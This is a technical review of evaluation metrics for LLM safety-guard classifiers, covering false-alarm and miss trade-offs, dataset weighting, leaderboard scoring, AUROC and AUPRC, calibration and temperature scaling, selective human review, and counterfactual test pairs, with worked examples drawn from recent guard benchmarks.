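| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33.3% (12) | 46.8% (12) | 58.6% (11) | 11.0% (3) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 24.9% (13) | 38.0% (13) | 55.6% (12) | 7.2% (1) |

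The false-alarm rates are calculated from the recall and precision that Harsh and colleagues report. (The confusion matrices in one of their figures disagree with their results table for most guards. The rates here follow the table, whose columns are consistent with one another.)

The test set has 35,938 harmless items (45.3% of the total), enough to measure false alarms. But they all come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text that an automatic tool, the Perspective API, has scored for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues count a text as harmless if its highest score across seven kinds of toxicity is 0.5 or below. With a cut-off of 0.3, only 7,479 of these texts would count as harmless. The other 79% score between 0.3 and 0.5, so many of the apparent false alarms may be reasonable verdicts on borderline text. Qwen3Guard's 46% is therefore a poor estimate of its false-alarm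 rate on ordinary chat. The larger 8B version flagged 9% of harmless prompts in Young's test and 29.3% in the Iris test.

Harsh and colleagues favor recall because they consider missing harmful content more dangerous than flagging harmless content, and they argue that high precision cannot make up for the misses. Their main example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which misses 75% of the harmful items even though about 81% of its flags are correct. The argument is strongest where one miss could be very serious. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* gives similar advice for clinical tools and child safety, but for consumer chat and creative tools it recommends giving priority to not flagging harmless content. Recall is also unaffected by the doubtful harmless items, but the harmful items have a similar weakness, since about 41% of them are RealToxicityPrompts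 texts that scored between 0.5 and 0.6, just above the cut-off.

The main problem with ranking by recall alone is that a program that flags everything would come first, with 100% recall. Its F1 on this test set would be 70.7%, enough for seventh place among the 14 guards. Ranking by recall also sets no limit on the number of false alarms for each extra catch. Qwen3Guard caught about 2,900 more harmful items than Nemotron and raised about 5,300 more false alarms, or 1.8 for each extra catch. If the same rates held on traffic where 1% of messages are harmful, Qwen3Guard would raise about 218 more false alarms for each extra catch. In 10,000 messages, it would catch about seven more harmful ones and flag about 1,460 more harmless ones.

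Harsh and colleagues report that their ranking is stable when the toxicity cut-off moves between 0.3 and 0.7, and Qwen3Guard has the highest recall at every cut-off they tried. But its F1 rank drops from first at 0.3 to second at 0.5 and tenth at 0.7. The share of items labelled harmful falls from 91% to 24% over that range, so more of Qwen3Guard's many flags are on items labelled harmless. Recall seems a reasonable way to choose among guards with acceptable false-alarm rates, but readers cannot tell which guards those are from a ranking that omits the rates.

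### Error directions and costs

*Safety-Flag* was designed to measure the two errors separately. It tests six general-purpose language models and four dedicated guards on the same items, 198 to 200 from each of seven benchmarks, about half of them harmful. The benchmarks are BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard, Aegis, ToxiGen (statements about social groups), Ethics (everyday moral judgements) and ToxiChat (Reddit-derived dialogues, unrelated to ToxicChat). The general-purpose models all receive the same instruction to choose between "flag" and "do not flag", while the guards use their own formats. *Safety-Flag* also measures how well the models' confidence matches their accuracy.

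| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Aegis 7B (guard) | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B (guard) | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (guard) | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (guard) | 3.8% | 50.2% |

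Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of harmful ones. The guards' rates exclude Ethics, which content-safety guards are not meant to judge. ShieldGemma misses most of the harmful items in BeaverTails because its policy covers only four kinds of harm. Of the four guards, WildGuard best balances false alarms against misses, but it has an advantage on the WildGuard benchmark because its training data overlaps with it. Aegis has the same advantage on the Aegis benchmark.

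*Safety-Flag* concludes that dedicated guards produce fewer false alarms than general-purpose models. This is true on average, because all four guards are below the general-purpose mean of 32.9%. However, much of that mean comes from Llama-3.1-8B, and both Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo have lower rates than Aegis.

To choose between models with opposite errors, *Safety-Flag* uses the rule

R = (1 − π)FA + πλMiss

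Here FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is the loss from one miss divided by the loss from one false alarm. R is the average loss per item, measured in false alarms. The model with the lowest R is the best choice for that application.

Take Gemma-2-9B, with error rates of 0.272 and 0.075, and OLMo-2-7B, with 0.098 and 0.541. Gemma has 0.174 more false alarms per harmless item, and OLMo has 0.466 more misses per harmful item. Their costs are equal when

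(1 − π) × 0.174 = πλ × 0.466

With λ = 1, this gives a crossover prevalence of π = 0.174 / (0.174 + 0.466), or 27%. OLMo has the lower weighted error below that prevalence, and Gemma has the lower weighted error above it. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the crossover falls to 0.174 / (0.174 + 4.66), or 3.6%. The next table adds the weighted error of running no guard, which has no false alarms and a miss rate of 1.

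| Prevalence | Cost of a miss | Gemma-2-9B | OLMo-2-7B | No guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 false alarm | 0.174 | 0.320 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 1 false alarm | 0.262 | 0.120 | 0.050 |
| 5% | 10 false alarms | 0.296 | 0.364 | 0.500 |

*Safety-Flag* recommends OLMo when 5% or less of content is harmful. But if misses and false positives count equally, OLMo beats both Gemma and no guard only when prevalence is between 18% and 27%. Below 18%, using no guard gives a lower weighted error than OLMo. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false positive, OLMo beats both only between 2.1% and 3.6%, and no guard is better than OLMo below 2.1%.

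The same calculation works for dedicated guards. Llama Guard 3 has fewer false alarms than WildGuard but more misses. At 1% prevalence, WildGuard is the better choice only if a miss is at least 35 times as bad as a false alarm. Many developers would accept that ratio for bomb-making instructions, but probably few would for mild insults. A single λ cannot represent both, so an application that faces several kinds of harm may need a separate calculation for each.

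Ranking by accuracy or recall also implies a choice of λ. With λ = 1 and the test set's own prevalence, R is the share of wrong verdicts, or one minus accuracy, so ranking by accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about classifiers in general. Ranking by recall corresponds to a λ so large that false alarms no longer matter.

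Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions that can be made one at a time from those that share a fixed budget. R suits a guard that blocks messages automatically, because the consequences of each verdict don't depend on the others. If human reviewers can check only 200 flagged messages a day, a false alarm may take the place of a harmful message. Flores and colleagues suggest measures such as precision among the top 200 items for that case.

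The error rates used to calculate R can depend on the prompt. *Safety-Flag* repeated part of the test with the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" swapped. On Ethics, OLMo's false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%, and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. Gemma changed in the opposite direction, from mostly false alarms to mostly misses, on two of the three benchmarks in this test. The reversal points of 27% and 3.6% therefore apply to these models under one particular prompt.

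### Averaging over datasets

Most comparisons use several datasets and combine the results into one number. Averaging over all items weights each dataset by its size, while averaging the per-dataset results weights all datasets equally.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents ResponseGuard, a 2B guard for text and images that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. The paper compares it with GuardReasoner-VL, a 3B guard that writes out its reasoning, and with that guard's more efficient version, Eco. ResponseGuard takes 68 milliseconds per verdict, about 150 times faster than GuardReasoner-VL, and has the highest average F1 on responses, weighted by dataset size.

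| Dataset | ResponseGuard | GuardReasoner-VL Eco | GuardReasoner-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 69.6 | 67.0 | 66.4 |
| BeaverTails | 86.3 | 85.4 | 85.2 |
| HarmBench | 83.4 | 84.7 | 85.8 |
| XSTest | 91.9 | 93.6 | 93.1 |
| WildGuardTest | 75.4 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| SPA-VL (images) | 71.60 | 72.01 | 71.19 |
| Average weighted by size | 77.31 | 77.14 | 76.56 |
| Average with equal weights | 79.7 | 80.0 | 79.6 |

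ResponseGuard beats Eco on only two of the six datasets, SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. These are the two largest text sets, with about two thirds of the text responses between them, and both come from the Peking University group. When all six datasets are weighted equally, as in the last row, Eco comes first. Na acknowledges that the claim is about the weighted average, not every dataset, and took the weighting from the earlier GuardReasoner-VL work. The evidence for ResponseGuard's speed is much stronger than the evidence for its 0.17-point lead, which may not be a real difference.

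Weighting matters even more in the 14-guard test. RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73% of the harmful items, so overall recall mostly reflects recall on that dataset. On StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, Qwen3Guard caught 55% of the 154 prompts, while Nemotron, WildGuard and three other guards caught them all. If the four datasets had equal weight, Nemotron would rank first with an average recall of 90.1%, and Qwen3Guard would rank sixth with 82.4%.

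Equal weights are also a problem, because they make those 154 prompts count as much as 31,583 texts from RealToxicityPrompts. Neither average describes performance in a real application unless the mix of datasets happens to resemble its traffic. Developers can choose weights that match their expected traffic, but only if the comparison includes results for each dataset.

### How two leaderboards combine scores

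Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ran its guard comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guards are among those tested, but says it conducted the analysis independently. The headline score is the average F1 over three prompt sets: 1,699 prompts from WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest. Each set has equal weight so that ToxicChat, with 70% of the prompts, doesn't dominate the average. A separate chart shows recall and specificity (the share of harmless items that a guard lets through).

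GuardRate, a leaderboard from the guard developer HiveTrace, combines scores in three steps:

1. For each dataset, it takes the harmonic mean of recall and specificity.
2. It groups related datasets, such as jailbreak tests, and takes the harmonic mean of their scores.
3. It takes the geometric mean of the group scores.

The first step removes the effect of prevalence, because neither rate depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items. A program that flags everything has a specificity of zero, so its GuardRate score is zero on any dataset that contains both classes, while its average F1 under Artificial Analysis' method would be about 45%. Applied to the 14-guard test, GuardRate's dataset formula ranks Qwen3Guard seventh (0.66) and Nemotron first (0.73).

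The geometric and harmonic means give more weight to a guard's worst results than the ordinary average does. If a guard scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three datasets, the ordinary average is 0.70, the geometric mean is 0.62 and the harmonic mean is 0.54. This favours guards with no serious weakness, but one dataset with wrong labels or an unusual policy can pull down a guard's overall score.

Datasets with only harmful items remain a weak point for GuardRate, which can score them only by recall. Oblakov and colleagues at HiveTrace used a geometric mean to combine 19 groups of benchmarks in their own test of 35 guards. Seven of the groups contained only attacks. F1 can also reward guards that flag nearly everything, even when a group contains both classes. On the English part of XSafety, the three guards with the highest scores (96.0, 73.0 and 71.7) each flagged at least 97.5% of the harmless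 items.

The choice of groups also affects the ranking. Oblakov and colleagues report that HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranked third of 35 on all 19 groups and fifth when three groups were excluded. Those three were HiveTrace's own datasets, which the team had also used during development.

*CircleGuardBench*, a leaderboard from the guard vendor White Circle, also includes speed in its score. It multiplies a guard's F1 scores and reduces the product for errors during the test and for slow responses. A guard with perfect accuracy but the slowest acceptable speed scores 0.7. A fast guard with two F1 scores of 0.85 would score about 0.72 and rank higher, despite making many more mistakes.

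## Metrics that use the guard's probabilities

The error rates in the previous section describe a guard at one threshold. If the guard also gives a probability, a tester can measure ordering (whether harmful items get higher scores than harmless ones) and calibration (whether verdicts with a probability of 90% are right 90% of the time). A guard can be good at one and poor at the other, so each needs its own metrics.

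### From two logits to an unsafe score

Before a guard such as Llama Guard writes a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the likelier the token. Only two logits matter for the verdict, those of "unsafe" and "safe" (some guards use "yes" and "no"). If *d* is the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe", then

unsafe score = exp(logit of "unsafe") / (exp(logit of "unsafe") + exp(logit of "safe")) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

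With logits of 5 for "unsafe" and 3 for "safe", *d* is 2 and the unsafe score is 0.88. Equal logits give a score of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the same verdict as picking the more likely word. The formula ignores the probability of any other token. For Qwen3Guard, a tester first has to decide whether the probability of "controversial" counts towards "unsafe".

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) replaces *d* in the formula with the difference between two log-likelihoods. Its guard, LLaDA-Guard, masks some of the words in a prompt or answer and measures how well it can predict them, once given the label "unsafe" and once given "safe".

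If a guard returns only a word, an item with *d* = 0.1 and an item with *d* = 10 look the same. The tester gets a single pair of error rates, and the developer has no threshold to adjust. Some testers instead prompt the model for a numerical confidence score, but models tend to output only a few values, so many items are tied.

Guards that reason before the verdict have logits, but the reasoning has usually reached a conclusion by the time the tester reads them, and that conclusion almost completely determines the verdict token. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) cut the reasoning off after each token and read the unsafe score at that point. The score for one harmless ToxicChat prompt rose from 9% to 99%, and the average over all false alarms also rose to near certainty. Some of the rise in the average is a selection effect, since a prompt counts as a false alarm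 only if its score ends above 50%, but that does not explain why the scores went so far past 50%.

The guard gives its wrong verdicts scores as close to 1 as its right ones, and the small differences between scores carry little information about which verdicts are right. Extreme scores alone would not cause this problem, because 0.9990 and 0.9999 still put two items in order.

### AUROC and AUPRC

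Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 raises both recall and the false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate at each threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item has a higher unsafe score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three harmful items score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful item has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random scores give 0.5. Prevalence doesn't affect the AUROC because every pair contains one harmful and one harmless item.

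AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which can be read as the average precision over all levels of recall. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which is about 0.07 on ToxicChat and over 0.5 on BeaverTails, so the same AUPRC means different things on different test sets.

Neither metric depends on the choice of threshold, so a guard can score well on both even if its default threshold is poorly set. Lek and colleagues report AUPRC and F1 at a threshold of 0.5 for 13 guards. On SafeRLHF, ShieldGemma 2B has an AUPRC of 90.9 but an F1 of only 26.2. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard 4B has the highest AUPRC (90.5) but an F1 of 69.0, while LLaDA-Guard has the highest F1 (77.6) with an AUPRC of 84.5. A developer who can label some traffic and choose a threshold should probably prefer Qwen3Guard here, while one who has to use the default would do better with LLaDA-Guard.

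### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

To compute this metric, a tester finds the lowest threshold that no more than, say, 1% of harmless items score above, then reports the share of harmful items that score above it. It suits deployment because operators often start from a limit on false alarms. A service with a million harmless messages a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them at a rate of 1%, and 100,000 at 10%. The metric also compares all guards at the same false-alarm rate, so a guard can't raise its recall just by flagging more items.

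AUROC averages a guard's detection rate over all false-alarm rates, including rates of 30% or 60% that no operator would accept. A high AUROC can therefore hide poor detection at low false-alarm rates, as two hypothetical guards show. Guard A gives its highest scores to 2% of the harmless items, then ranks all the harmful items above the remaining harmless ones. Guard B ranks 60% of the harmful items above everything else and scores the other 40% no differently from harmless text.

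| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| AUPRC, half the items harmful | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| AUPRC, 7% of the items harmful | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Recall at 1% false alarms | 0% | 60% |

Guard A has a nearly perfect AUROC, but it catches no harmful items when the false positive rate is limited to 1%, because the threshold must be above the scores of half of those badly misjudged harmless items. Whether A or B has the higher AUPRC depends on the prevalence of harmful items.

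Chegini and colleagues found a milder case of this in real models. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on safety labels with written reasoning, and compared its scores with the reasoning on and off. With reasoning, the model was 80.6% accurate at its default threshold, where it caught 76.9% of harmful items and flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. When they tightened the threshold to flag only 1% of harmless items, it caught 13.8% of harmful ones with reasoning and 40.0% without. If 1% of messages were harmful, about 12% of flags at this stricter setting would be right with reasoning and 29% without. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, QwQ-32B, a general-purpose reasoning model with no safety fine-tuning, caught 16.8% of harmful items with reasoning and 30.6% without.

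*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports an even larger gap. It compares LeanGuard, a classifier with 0.4B parameters that outputs only labels, with GuardReasoner-1B, which was trained on the same corpus but reasons before giving a label. Their average F1 scores are close, at 82.9 for LeanGuard and 82.1 for GuardReasoner-1B, but at a 1% false-alarm rate LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and GuardReasoner-1B caught 10.1%. Rescaling the scores can't close this gap, because recall at a fixed false-alarm rate depends only on their order. But LeanGuard also has a different architecture and newer pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Chegini and colleagues changed only whether the model reasoned, so their comparison is better evidence of that effect.

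The two papers report different effects of reasoning on average performance. Chegini and colleagues found accuracy gains of up to 11 points. Na trained the same 1B model with and without reasoning and got an F1 of 81.4 both times. Generating the reasoning again changed the verdict on only about 5% of inputs, which suggests that the reasoning in Na's guard mostly justified a verdict the model would have given anyway. The results may differ because Na trained a separate version to answer directly, while a model that learned to reason first may do worse when a tester turns the reasoning off.

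Reasoning does not always lower recall at strict limits. In hallucination detection, where the model checks whether an answer agrees with its source documents, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the bad answers on one medical dataset with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging each item's scores with and without reasoning raised this to 79.2%. Chegini and colleagues tested this averaging only on hallucination detection, and it requires running the model twice. For safety, they found a partial remedy that needs only one run. With reasoning on, telling QwQ-32B to flag a text only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%.

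Stated confidence did worst in the tests. When QwQ-32B gave a number from 0 to 100, its recall at 1% false alarms averaged 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, and recall was zero on several datasets. The stated numbers ranked items in mostly the same order as the token scores, but ties lower recall when the false-alarm limit is strict. For example, if 4% of harmless items get the value 100, only a threshold that flags nothing keeps false alarms below 1%.

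A strict limit also makes the threshold uncertain. On 1,000 harmless items, a 1% limit allows ten false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. A guard that stays within the limit on the test could raise false alarms at almost twice that rate in use. On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, the limit allows two false alarms, and the range widens to roughly 0.1% to 2.9%. Chegini and colleagues also set the threshold separately for each test set, using its labels. A deployed guard has one threshold for all its traffic, so its recall at the same overall false-alarm rate could be quite different.

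### Measuring calibration

Calibration matters when the probability enters a calculation. If a miss is again as bad as λ false alarms, the expected harm, measured in false alarms, is λ × *s* for letting through an item with unsafe score *s* and 1 − *s* for flagging it. Flagging is better when *s* is above 1 / (1 + λ), which is about 0.09 if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold is only right if about 9% of the items with a score of 0.09 are harmful.

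The usual metric is expected calibration error, or ECE. It uses the guard's confidence in its verdict, which is the unsafe score for flagged items and one minus the unsafe score for the others. The tester sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compares mean confidence with accuracy in each bin. For *N* verdicts, of which *n* fall in a given bin,

ECE = sum over bins of (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

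Here is an invented example with 100 verdicts in three bins:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Mean confidence | Correct | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 60 | 0.97 | 51 (85%) | 0.12 | 0.072 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.76 | 21 (70%) | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.55 | 6 (60%) | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.095, or 9.5%. The guard is overconfident in the first two bins and slightly underconfident in the third, and both kinds of error increase the ECE.

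A useless guard can have a perfect ECE. Suppose 7% of a test set is harmful and a guard gives every item an unsafe score of 0.07. It labels every item safe with 93% confidence and is right 93% of the time, so its ECE is zero even though its recall is zero.

Two other metrics avoid bins and penalize such a program for failing to separate the classes. With *y* = 1 for harmful items and 0 for harmless ones,

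Brier score = average of (*s* − *y*)²

log loss = average of −[*y* × ln *s* + (1 − *y*) × ln(1 − *s*)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. They differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident errors. If a guard gives a harmless item a 0.5 probability of being harmful, the penalty is 0.25 under the Brier score and 0.69 under log loss. At a probability of 0.99, the penalties are 0.98 and 4.6. The Brier penalty is at most 1 per item, while log loss has no upper limit, so a few near-certain mistakes can dominate it.

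### Temperature scaling

The standard correction for overconfidence divides the logits by a number *T*, called the temperature, before computing the score:

scaled score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d* / *T*))

A tester picks the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on labelled items. If *T* is 3, the probability for an item with *d* = 6 falls from 0.998 to 0.88, and for one with *d* = 3 it falls from 0.95 to 0.73. Dividing every *d* by the same positive number keeps the items in the same order, so AUROC, AUPRC and recall at a fixed false-alarm rate stay the same. Verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 don't change either, because *d* keeps its sign. Verdicts at any other threshold can change, so a developer who uses one has to move it after rescaling the scores.

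### What tests of calibration have found

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the first broad audit of guard calibration, covering nine guards and twelve benchmarks. For prompt classification, average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. For response classification, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a Llama-based classifier from the HarmBench project. Several guards, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

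The averages hide large differences between datasets. WildGuard had an ECE of 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI Moderation. ECE also depended on which model wrote the responses. On responses to jailbreak prompts, WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% when Qwen wrote them and 37.3% when Koala, an older chatbot, did. Some of these subsets are small, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that a guard's calibration carries over to a different protected model.

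A high ECE can also come from underconfidence, when verdicts are right more often than their confidence implies. On the jailbreak prompts themselves, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. With that F1, at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. At least 21 of the 34.9 points must therefore come from underconfidence.

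Liu and colleagues then tried temperature scaling. They chose the temperature on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets, because most of them have no separate set for tuning. It helped little, as no guard's average ECE on prompts fell by more than 2.2 points, and MD-Judge's ECE on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

They also tried contextual calibration, which corrects for the guard's bias toward one verdict, measured on an empty input. One version of the Aegis guard gave "safe" a probability of only 29% when the prompt was a single space. The correction adds the same constant to every *d*, so it keeps the order of the items but can change verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. It lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six guards, by up to 2.9 points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

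*Safety-Flag* had much better results with temperature scaling. A single temperature for each general-purpose model cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, so all the models were overconfident before scaling. The results were probably better mainly because *Safety-Flag* chose the temperature on half of its pooled items and tested it on the other half, so both halves had the same mix of sources. The models also differ, since Liu and colleagues tested only dedicated guards. Still, a developer using temperature scaling should choose the temperature on labelled traffic from the application.

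*Safety-Flag* also computed ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B, which flags 85% of harmless items, has an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B, which misses more than half of the harmful items, has an ECE of 31% on harmful items and 6% on harmless ones. Its ECE over all items is still the lowest of the five models in the main ranking, at 12.7%. Dedicated guards had an average ECE of 13% on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data, compared with 20.5% for general-purpose models.

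Lek and colleagues report that strong classifiers can also be badly calibrated. The table shows seven of the 13 guards they tested. AUPRC and F1 are averages over six datasets. The calibration metrics also cover PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. All values are multiplied by 100.

| Guard | AUPRC | F1 | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 82.8 | 13.8 | 11.3 | 48.3 |
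| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 84.8 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 47.9 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 84.9 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 32.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 90.6 | 82.3 | 11.8 | 10.8 | 35.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 78.1 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 47.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1 | 75.8 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 168.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 77.3 | 35.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 | 64.2 |

Qwen3Guard orders items best, with an AUPRC almost seven points above Llama Guard 3's, but it also has a higher ECE than Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 4 has an unusually high log loss, more than twice the 69 that a program would get by always answering 0.5, even though Llama Guard 4 is clearly the better classifier. Its Brier score is unremarkable, so the likely cause is a small number of errors with scores extremely close to 0 or 1.

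LLaDA-Guard has the best value on all three calibration metrics, but Lek and colleagues both built it and chose the tests. It leads WildGuard by less than 0.1 points on F1 and by about 2.2 points on ECE, and more than half of the ECE lead comes from PHTest. Since PHTest contains only harmless prompts, a confident guard's ECE there is close to its false-alarm rate. WildGuard flags 23% of the prompts and has an ECE of 24%, while LLaDA-Guard flags 12% and has an ECE of 15%. Much of LLaDA-Guard's apparent advantage in calibration therefore reflects its lower false-alarm rate.

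### When accuracy drives the calibration ranking

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, study this problem directly. Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence *q* and is right with a frequency *a*. Then

ECE = |*a* − *q*|

Brier score = *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*)

A model can get a better calibration score than another just by making fewer mistakes. Suppose two models always state 95% confidence, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 80%. The first has an ECE of 5% and a Brier score of 0.09, while the second has an ECE of 15% and a Brier score of 0.18.

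To control for accuracy, Yang and colleagues compare models in three further ways. The first uses only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The second keeps all the questions but reweights one model's answers until its share of correct answers matches the other's. In the third, both models rate the same set of candidate answers. In 265 of 720 comparisons, the model with the better raw score had the worse score after the adjustment. When they repeatedly redrew the questions at random, 122 of these reversals held up in at least 95% of the draws, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversals in about one in six comparisons.

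The models in this study were general-purpose models answering factual and reasoning questions, so the rate of reversals may differ for guards. But the arithmetic behind the problem applies to any classifier.

The adjustment can also mislead. A model that always states 90% and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always states 80% and is right 80% of the time. Reweighting the first model's answers until only 80% are correct gives it an ECE of 10%, so the second model seems better. Raw ECE is more relevant to a developer who will use a guard's probabilities as they are, because it measures how far those probabilities are from the guard's actual accuracy. Adjusted ECE is more useful for comparing methods, such as testing whether a new way of training improves the confidence estimates themselves. When two guards differ in accuracy, a small difference in raw ECE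 is weak evidence that one has better confidence estimates.

### Sending doubtful verdicts to people

An operator can let the guard handle the items it is most confident about and send the rest to human reviewers. Coverage is the share of items the guard handles alone, and selective risk is its error rate on those items. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. To summarize it, a tester sorts the *N* verdicts from most to least confident and averages the risk over every possible cut-off:

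AURC = (1 / *N*) × sum over *k* from 1 to *N* of the error rate among the *k* most confident verdicts

Suppose five verdicts, ordered from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The cumulative error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the AURC is their average, 0.20. A random order would give an expected AURC equal to the overall error rate, 0.40. Lower is better, but a low AURC can come from few errors overall or from errors that mostly have low confidence, so it is useful to report the overall error rate as well.

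In *Safety-Flag*, reviewing the less confident half of the items lowered the error rate on the other half for every model. The rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from about 32% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B have almost the same ECE, so ECE would not have helped choose between them for this purpose. Temperature scaling would not help either, because it leaves the order of confidence unchanged.

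In the same study, the six general-purpose models also stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six, the stated values had a lower ECE than the token probabilities but a higher AURC. Stated confidence was therefore better calibrated on average but worse at ranking answers by how likely they were to be wrong.

Reviewing half of all items would mean people reading 5,000 messages a day on a service that receives 10,000, so the error rate at 90% or 95% coverage would be more useful to most operators. Sorting by confidence also treats missed unsafe items and false alarms as equally bad. An item with an unsafe score of 0.2 gets a "safe" verdict with 80% confidence and may never reach a reviewer, although a one-in-five chance of serious harm would justify a review.

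Some commercial guards return a verdict but no score. For these, *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trains a second model that reads the text and the guard's verdict and estimates the probability that the verdict is right. The method is intended for services whose privacy rules forbid people from reading users' messages, so doubtful cases would have to go to a stronger automated check. The paper tests it with three guards and 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text, always on a dataset that the second model had not seen in training.

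The guards' error rates on this material were between 33% and 44% over all items. Sorting verdicts by the second model's estimates lowered AURC from those levels to between 0.17 and 0.22. With the best second model for each guard, an operator could keep 37.5% to 52.0% of verdicts at an error rate of 15%, or 23.8% to 36.1% at 10%. The estimates were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of at least 20%, and Faulkner and colleagues advise against reading them as probabilities. They recommend choosing the cut-off from measured error rates, which requires labelled data similar to the real traffic.

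The study compared the second model's ordering of verdicts only with a random order, so it doesn't show that a second model sorts verdicts better than the guard's own score would. All three guards have open weights, so their verdict-token probabilities were available, but the study treated the guards as if only the verdict were visible.

The most accurate second model tested was GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples in its prompt, and it gave no probabilities. It judged correctly whether Granite Guardian's verdict was right 84% of the time, while the guard itself was right only 58% of the time. With two possible verdicts, anyone who knows that one is wrong also knows the right one. Much of this gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better classifier than the guard, which has 2B parameters. An operator who can afford to run GPT-5.4 on every message could use it as the guard.

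## Counterfactual pairs: changing one thing and watching the verdict

The metrics so far score each item separately. A guard can do well on them by relying on a cue that happens to accompany harm in the test set, such as the word "kill". A tester can expose this with counterfactual pairs, changing one thing in an input and comparing the guard's verdicts on the two versions.

### Edits that keep the label and edits that reverse it

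In a label-keeping pair, the edit doesn't change whether the item is harmful, so the verdict should stay the same. The edit might, for example, reword a refusal or translate a harmless question. In a label-reversing pair, a small edit makes a harmless item harmful or a harmful item harmless, so the verdict should change.

A test needs both designs because a guard that is too sensitive to wording fails on label-keeping pairs, while one that relies on topic or vocabulary fails on label-reversing pairs, whose members share both. A program that always answers "safe" gives consistent verdicts on every label-keeping pair but gets every label-reversing pair wrong.

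Label-reversing tests of this kind go back to contrast sets, which Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) propose in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They suggest that the people who built a dataset make small edits to some of its test items, usually changing the right answer, such as replacing a few phrases to turn a negative film review into a positive one. A model passes only if it gets every member of the set right, a criterion they call contrast consistency.

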